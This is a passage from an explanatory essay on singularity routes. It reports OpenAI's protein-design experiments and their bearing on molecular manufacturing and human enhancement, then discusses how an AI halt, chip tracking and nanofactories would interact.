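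In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and asked it to design small proteins that would attach to a marked place on each. A specialised program then proposed the amino acid sequences, and other programs helped choose candidates. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that the laboratory tested 322 candidates, of which 35 (about 11%) bound to their targets. Eighteen of the 35 were for one target, and another target had only one. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported higher success rates, though these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs beforehand and what they count as binding.

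In a second experiment, the model wrote new sequences for known small binding proteins. For one target, 75 of 88 designs bound, and for another only 8 of 59 did. The model was still weak at predicting the complete structure of a protein.

Some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. OpenAI's evidence against this includes a new shape for which the model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions and both showed signs of binding. This is only one shape, so the question remains open.

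These results matter most for the soft route to molecular manufacturing, because building a protein machine requires designing parts that bind to each other in the right places. In the first experiment, the laboratory needed about nine candidates for each success. At that rate, if a device needed ten different joints and each was equally hard to design, finding them one at a time would take about 90 tests. Building the whole device without testing the joints first would work about once in four billion attempts. In these experiments, researchers did not try to design proteins that move a load or hold a reactive molecule steady, which a useful machine would also have to do.

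The results also matter for the design limit, which Hall expected software to overcome without general intelligence. General models are now learning to design molecules, and companies are also improving them for many other purposes. If that continues, design software good enough for a nanofactory may arrive only shortly before superintelligence, or after it. Specialised software could still get there first. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, says key stages still need specialised systems.

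AI has less to offer human enhancement. OpenAI's models can rank changes to a protein's sequence by their effect on its stability or binding, which may help scientists understand edits that prevent disease. But this helps little with the many tiny genetic effects behind intelligence, and it wouldn't shorten the time children take to grow up.

### When the other routes would matter again

As of late 2026, a singularity from nanotechnology or genetic engineering without AI is mainly hypothetical. Nobody has built a nanofactory, and children whose parents chose embryos for intelligence are still very young. Either technology would have to overtake AI, which already helps design molecules and run microscopes.

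A long halt to AI would change this, because work on nanotechnology and genetic engineering could continue. Human enhancement would have the decades it needs. But Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to eventually build a safe superintelligence, so their plan would only delay a singularity in the strict sense.

Nanotechnology would make the halt harder to maintain. Scher and colleagues propose tracking AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies make them and training a leading model takes thousands. They warn that monitoring could become impossible if such hardware spread widely. A nanofactory could make powerful computers anywhere, so governments would have to control what nanofactories made or prevent people from building nanofactories. Bostrom's 1998 argument would then apply again, since cheap hardware would make it easier to build a machine mind in secret.

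The other routes would also matter if AI stopped improving when it was good at design but no better than people overall. It could then supply nanofactories with many new designs without being superintelligent. This is the most plausible way for a nanotechnology singularity in the broad sense to happen and last, though AI would still have done much of the design work.

An engineered virus or mirror bacteria could escape and cause a disaster before anyone builds a superintelligence that might help stop them.
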